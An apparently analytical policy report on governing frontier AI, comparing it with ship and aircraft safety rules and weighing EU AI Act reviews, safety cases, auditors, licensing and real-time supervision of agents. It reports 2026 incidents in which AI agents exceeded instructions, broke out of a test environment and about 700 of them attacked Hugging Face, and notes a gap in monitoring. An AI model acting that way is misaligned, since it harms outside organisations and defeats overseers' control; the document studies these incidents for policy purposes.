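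Selena Deckelmann, Wikimedia's head of product and technology, said that OpenAI had acknowledged its agents' unpredictability but must also accept responsibility for preventing and monitoring the risk. She added that AI companies were doing nowhere near enough to make their systems safe. Her view is not neutral, since Wikimedia had to clean up after the agents. But Wikimedia never agreed to take part in OpenAI's tests, and it has no seat on the board committees that will review the audits.

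## Proposals for AI rules that can absorb new kinds of system

Proposals for AI rules that keep pace with the technology often borrow from older safety regulation. For example, Mark and Scher's *Governing AI R&D* (2025) uses the FAA, the FDA and the American nuclear regulator as models for approving AI. Whether that makes sense depends on how closely frontier AI resembles the products those agencies oversee.

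### How far frontier AI resembles ships and aircraft

New classes of AI system arrive much faster than new classes of aircraft. The final ETOPS rule came about 33 years after the first Airbus A300, but it still dealt with twin-engine jets. Less than four years separate ChatGPT from GPT-6 Astra, and reasoning models and agents appeared in between. *Designing Policymaking Mechanisms for Regulatory Dynamism* (Cohen, Edwards and colleagues, 2025) cites a GAO study in which sixteen American rules took about four years on average. An agency that began such a rule when ChatGPT came out would still have been working on it when Astra did. The speed also has an advantage. Companies replace models within a few years, while ships stay in service for decades, so a rule for new models would cover most use fairly soon.

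Engineers had an equation for parametric rolling and could check it in a tank, but nobody has one that predicts when an AI agent will exceed its instructions. Winter and Bullock note that an AI system may have abilities its makers don't know about at first. Asking the system doesn't settle the matter. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that an AI's plausible account of its own reasoning has no necessary connection with the truth. But AI tests are much easier to repeat. The ZIM Kingston's investigators got 114 successful runs from their scale model, whereas a developer can run an agent thousands of times on one task. Ships also didn't get a rule quickly, even though engineers had a good physical theory.

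A ship's officers have some time to act on advice. In the ZIM Kingston tests, the rolling took 2 to 12.5 minutes to begin. An agent can take hundreds of actions before anyone reads about the first, so guidance that relies on an alert operator suits agents even less than ships. But software can enforce its own limits, for example through a permission system that stops an agent from sending a payment, while a manual can't stop a captain from steering into dangerous waves. Reed and colleagues argue that companies must restrict agents by technical means, because a policy of reviewing their decisions afterwards isn't enough. Such restrictions can also fail, as they did in the incidents of 2026.

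Investigators of a shipping accident can commission their own scale-model tests, but most evidence about an AI agent is in its developer's logs. According to Reed and colleagues, the developer knows a model's weaknesses but not how customers will use it, and customers don't know the weaknesses. Commercial confidentiality keeps them from pooling what they know. The logs can, however, be far more detailed than a ship's records.

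An AI developer can often contain a failure more easily than a shipowner can. It can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers or correct it for every customer at once, whereas ships have to be repaired one at a time. But if the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can keep a copy and the developer can't recall it. Mark and Scher also worry about harm that leaves no chance to learn from it. The United States created the FAA after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, and they think a similar response might come too late for AI that surpasses human intelligence. Their argument depends on a forecast about future systems, but if the forecast is right, it is a strong reason not to wait for an accident.

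The comparison with AI is therefore more reliable for how regulators behave than for the hazards themselves. Officials left the lifeboat table unchanged for eighteen years, and the FDA took sixteen years to draft new software guidance. Scarce evidence, competing priorities and opposition from firms can delay an AI agency just as easily. The technical differences are much larger than the institutional ones, so the 28 years without a binding test for parametric rolling can't be used as a forecast for AI.

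### Scheduled reviews and powers to amend

The simplest remedy for outdated rules is to require regular reviews, as the EU's AI Act does. The European Commission's *Article 112* gives the full review clause as it stood before the 2026 amendment. Under that version, the Commission must consider every year whether to change the list of high-risk uses in Annex III and the list of banned practices in Article 5. By August 2028 it must also consider adding whole new areas to Annex III, and by August 2029 it must review the entire Act. It must then repeat both reviews every four years.

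The Commission can make some changes through delegated acts, measures it adopts under powers the law has given it. Article 51 says that it "shall" use them to amend the training-compute threshold, and to add benchmarks and indicators, when necessary to reflect the state of the art. This is worded as a duty, but someone has to judge when a change is necessary. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the Commission can also update the criteria for designating a model as a systemic risk.

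Other parts are harder to change. The Commission can add a use to Annex III only if it falls within one of the eight existing areas and is at least as risky as the uses already there. Changes to the banned practices require new legislation. Winter and Bullock add that the Act's focus on models rather than the companies that make them is fixed in the law.

The first yearly review shows that scheduling reviews achieves little on its own. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) appeared on 20 May 2026, almost 22 months after the Act entered into force. The AI Office had questioned member governments in May and June 2025, so their answers were about a year old by then. Most of the governments present saw no need to change the banned practices, because enforcement hadn't begun and they had little experience to judge by.

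One government suggested a ban on AI systems intended to develop or spread malware. The Commission thought other EU laws covered the risk well enough, but marked the subject for further monitoring. Less than two months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The suggested ban concerned a similar risk, though it might not have applied to these agents, since OpenAI hadn't built them to spread malware.

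The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), dated 8 July, added AI-generated intimate imagery to the list of banned practices, according to the National Law Review. Legislators made this change by ordinary amendment while the yearly review still recorded that governments wanted to wait.

Annual reviews can easily end up repeating that it is too early to say. But they require few resources, and they put suggestions like the one about malware on the public record. They would probably be more useful if reviewers addressed a narrower question, such as which systems released in the past year can't be assessed with existing tests.

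Cohen and colleagues want agencies to go further and write rules with adjustable numbers. Officials could, for instance, raise or lower a limit on how often people can repost a message as they saw its effects. The FAA did something similar with permitted diversion times. Winter and Bullock use California's SB 1047 to show the problem with putting the number in the statute. The bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and changing that number would have required another bill. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent under $6 million on the final training run of the model underlying its leading reasoning system. The two figures may not include the same costs, but the gap is large enough to show how quickly a fixed threshold can become outdated.

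### Guidance that expires

Guidance can stay in use long after the products have changed. Reed and colleagues report that the British data protection regulator's guidance on AI still covers only systems that predate generative AI. One remedy is to give each guidance document an end date, by which the authority must replace it with a binding rule, renew it and explain why, or withdraw it. An end date would have required the FDA to make the decision it kept postponing about its 2005 software guidance.

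Cohen and colleagues favour regular updates but oppose automatic expiry for rules because they think it would worsen agencies' paralysis. An agency with few staff could spend its time renewing old texts, and an industry that disliked a rule would only have to delay until it lapsed. Their argument is about binding rules, but letting guidance expire can also do harm. If IMO's 2007 circular had lapsed after five years, captains would have had no official advice on parametric rolling in head seas from 2012, eight years before the interim criteria appeared.

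Winter and Bullock recommend considering "if-then commitments", rules that take effect only when a specified event occurs. The event could be a deadline, after which interim criteria would become binding unless the authority published its reasons for waiting. Delay would then no longer favour those who want no rule. This approach would still require a workable test, as the EU's postponement of its high-risk duties shows.

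### Incident reports that force a decision

The law could also require a regulator to reconsider a rule after certain kinds of incident. In a modest American version of this, the Secretary of Transportation must answer each National Transportation Safety Board recommendation in writing within 90 days and give reasons for rejecting any. For AI, the law could list types of failure, such as an agent entering an outside organisation's systems, and require the regulator to publish a decision within a few months of such a failure on whether existing rules cover it.

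This would address the eight-year wait for new guidance after the APL China accident. Regulators couldn't have written a stability test in ninety days, but they could have admitted that the 1995 circular had a gap.

The EU already requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents, and the Commission consulted incident databases for its first yearly review. But Article 112 of the AI Act schedules reviews at fixed intervals, and an incident doesn't bring one forward.

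A reporting duty can't cover incidents the developer hasn't noticed, and OpenAI took months to find some of those involving its agents. A trigger based on the number of incidents would also penalise companies that search their records thoroughly. One confirmed case of a new kind of failure would be a better trigger for the review.

Employees can fill some of the gaps if they can report problems safely. According to Winter and Bullock, the special protections in California's SB 53 apply only to staff whose job is to assess, manage or address catastrophic risks. A federal bill from Senator Chuck Grassley would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, even if nobody has broken a law.

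### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer writes it, and a regulator or other reviewer decides whether it is convincing. The developer has to explain why the known tests are enough for a new design, so officials don't have to foresee every new hazard and write a test for it. Under this approach, the owner of a large container ship in the 1990s would have had to argue that still-water criteria fitted mainly to small ships were adequate for a wide hull with a flared bow.

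Mark and Scher want AI developers to make a safety case for release before development begins. The EU's code of practice is less demanding. A company that follows it writes a general framework for managing risks, then reports on how each model complies with it. A model could comply perfectly with a weak framework. In a full safety case, the company would also have to defend the framework.

The FAA accepted a safety assessment for the Boeing 787 that relied on an assumption Boeing had neither discussed nor justified. A developer writing a safety assessment of its own AI agent can make the same omission without intending to deceive.

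Supporters can answer that the problem was that the assumption was hidden, and that a good safety case has to list its assumptions with evidence for each. Outsiders could then challenge them one at a time. For example, if a company assumed that an agent can't reach the internet during testing, reviewers could try to break out of the test environment, as OpenAI's own agents did during its September pause. This answer is good when the assumption can be tested. It is weaker for claims about how an agent will behave after months of use, which nobody yet has an agreed way to measure.

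Safety cases also face a legal difficulty in the United States. Mark and Scher explain that a court may strike down an agency's decision as arbitrary if the agency lacks clear criteria or applies them inconsistently. But safety cases are attractive because officials don't have to fix the criteria in advance. An American regulator would probably need some minimum tests alongside the safety case.

### Outside auditors and embedded evaluators

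Auditors could check the evidence that companies hold. Winter and Bullock want them to assess both whether a company's safety policy is adequate and whether the company follows it. Compliance is easier to assess, but auditors who checked only compliance would approve a company that followed a bad policy.

California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, proposed that the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. Developers could have used a certificate as a defence in certain lawsuits. Another California bill from that year, AB 1405, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would take reports of misconduct by them.

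A legal defence would give developers a good reason to cooperate, much as permission to fly longer routes did for airlines, but it would also give them a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. Winter and Bullock note that the two best-known plans for private AI regulation both rely on a competent government office to license the private regulators and remove bad ones. Private certification therefore reduces officials' work but still requires expert officials.

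An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company for a long period and can see systems before release. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed such evaluators in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic had committed to the idea and that Sam Altman had pledged that OpenAI would match it.

Having outside evaluators work alongside a developer's staff would fit the incidents of 2026 better than an audit after release, because most of those incidents happened during training or testing. The pilot review of OpenAI by METR and Redwood Research also suggests that outsiders find things the company has missed. But a company that invites evaluators in can restrict what they see or ask them to leave. A law could address this by guaranteeing access and letting a regulator choose the evaluators. Evaluators who work beside a developer's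 staff for a year may also come to share their assumptions. This is harder to prevent, though regular rotation might help.

### Approval before training or release

Mark and Scher describe a stricter system in which a company needs a government licence. The licence could be required before training a model, before publishing its weights, or before letting customers use it through an API, the interface that connects their software to the model. Nuclear power is the closest precedent because a company needs a permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to operate it.

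A licence would keep a new class of AI system out of use until officials had a workable test for it, whereas container ships kept sailing while the IMO worked on its criteria. Requiring approval before training would also cover the period when agents did most of their known damage in 2026.

No American agency has this power. Courts expect Congress to clearly authorise rules of great economic or political importance, and Mark and Scher conclude that a new statute would be necessary. Even with a statute, the ordinary procedure can take up to 240 days, not counting drafting time. White House review can take up to 90 days before a proposal and another 90 before the final rule, with 30 to 60 days for public comment in between. Mark and Scher estimate that getting permission to collect information from companies can take up to 208 days, but the steps they list add up to 268 if the last 60-day review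 is included. They want Congress to exempt an AI regulator from much of this process.

Winter and Bullock oppose licensing for now, arguing that officials are bad at predicting technology and that early rules are hard to remove. Their example is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which regulated home taping. The personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost immediately. They also doubt that restrictions in democracies would make catastrophe less likely, since authoritarian states would continue their own research.

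The point about prediction is a good argument against a licence that describes today's models in detail, but a weaker one against a licence granted in stages. ETOPS worked that way, and an AI regulator could allow an agent to operate first in a closed environment, then with a few customers, and only later with open access to the internet. However, the FAA had a reliable measure to guide each step, the rate of engine shutdowns, and agents have no equivalent yet. Even a staged national licence can't address the argument about foreign competition.

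### Preparing to regulate

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock propose that governments avoid heavy rules for now while building the capacity to regulate later. They assume that AI as significant as the industrial revolution may arrive within ten years and that nobody knows what form it will take. They also assume that some government oversight will then be unavoidable and that the capacity for it takes years to build. They call the strategy radical because they would spend almost any amount of money on it.

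Winter and Bullock propose reporting duties, outside audits, government testing of models, better security against theft and much faster hiring of experts. They also want agencies to define which models count as frontier models, so that legislators don't have to pass a new law whenever the technology changes. Most of these measures would impose little burden. Under a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed, about five companies would each have had to send the government one email every few months. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

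This strategy addresses the shortage of evidence that makes early decisions hard, because a government that has been testing models for years will know more when it has to decide. Winter and Bullock's reasoning about cost is less convincing. They say a measure with a 95 per cent chance of being useless would still be worth the money. That might justify a large budget, but it doesn't help anyone choose between measures, which is necessary because experts are scarcer than money.

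Critics may fear that an agency with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock reply that elected bodies should supervise the agency, and that powers to collect information and hire staff are not easily abused. They leave wider emergency powers off their list because of the danger of government abuse.

Winter and Bullock want governments to be ready to act when it becomes clear that regulation is necessary, but clear evidence about parametric rolling in container ships didn't lead the IMO to make a binding rule. Winter and Bullock also report that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so an American government might know exactly what was wrong and still lack the power to act. If-then rules would help, because legislators could agree on the trigger and the consequence before the dispute began. Winter and Bullock mention such rules only briefly, but their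 strategy seems to need them.

They can fairly say that their programme is easier to enact than a licensing law, and that people who favour licences can support it in the meantime. They also opposed the ten-year ban on state AI laws that the US Senate removed from a 2025 budget bill by 99 votes to 1. They argue that the ban would have stopped states from acting while the federal government still had no rules of its own.

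### Supervising agents in use

Reed and colleagues start from firms that use agents in already regulated activities, such as banking. Agents weaken regulators' assumptions that a firm understands the risks of its own technology, that people make the decisions, and that the firm can explain what went wrong.

Reed and colleagues first propose bringing AI suppliers under the rules that govern their customers. Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, already requires firms that outsource computing to make their suppliers promise to disclose developments that could affect the service, cooperate with the regulator, and give access to data and premises. As a result, outsourcing companies now offer special terms for financial firms. Since 2025, the Treasury has had a stronger power to designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system.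 A designated supplier faces annual self-assessments and regular testing. Reed and colleagues expect the few large model developers to become candidates for designation once banks depend on them.

This would reach knowledge that a bank can't obtain by itself. But developers could face conflicting demands from regulators in many countries, and foreign governments may object. Reed and colleagues acknowledge both problems and call for international coordination, which works reasonably well in finance but poorly for online content. They also suggest that the large AI providers might have to analyse risks to the whole system, because regulators may lack the expertise. Microsoft, a large AI supplier, funded the research. The funding doesn't seem to have softened the proposals much, since most would add to suppliers' duties, but having the large providers analyse system-wide risks would give them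 considerable influence over how others see their risks.

The second proposal is a performance standard under which an agent should do at least as well as a human would in the same situation, until regulators have better measures. British law already uses a similar test for self-driving cars. The standard doesn't depend on how a system works, and professionals can judge an agent's decisions much as they judge one another's. Reed and colleagues argue that firms already accept the risk of an employee going rogue. The analogy with an employee fails when many agents act together, as when about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. A standard for one competent employee offers little guidance on hundreds of copies that can fail together.

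The third proposal is real-time supervision, in which reviewers would see an agent's logs while it was working and might have the authority to suspend it. A 2026 review for the FCA recommended that the regulator use its own AI agents for this. Some automation is unavoidable because nobody could read so many logs unaided. But the supervising system could share the weaknesses of the system it monitors, and METR and Redwood have already found a gap in OpenAI's monitoring. The power to suspend an agent helps only if someone notices the problem in time. Real-time supervision would still improve on reviews after the event, which can't stop an agent.

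### Law, pledges and paper

Few of these proposals are binding. The table shows how far each had got by autumn 2026.

| Proposal | Position |
|---|---|
| Yearly review of high-risk uses and banned practices | Law in the EU; first report in May 2026 |
| Power to amend the compute threshold | Law in the EU; number unchanged |
| Guidance that expires unless replaced | Paper |
| Incident reports to a regulator | Law in the EU for models with systemic risk |
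| Duty to reconsider a rule after an incident | Paper for AI |
| Published safety frameworks | Law in California for large developers |
| Risk framework and report for each model | EU code of practice, an optional way to meet binding duties |
| Full safety case before development or release | Paper as a general legal duty |
| Auditors the company chooses | Pledge, in the White House accord |
| Embedded evaluators | Pledge by Anthropic and OpenAI |
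| Licence before training or release | Paper in the United States |
| Radical optionality | Partly law, through transparency and reporting duties; the rest is paper |
| Designation of critical suppliers in finance | Law in Britain; AI developers are possible candidates |
| Human-level standard and real-time supervision for agents | Paper |
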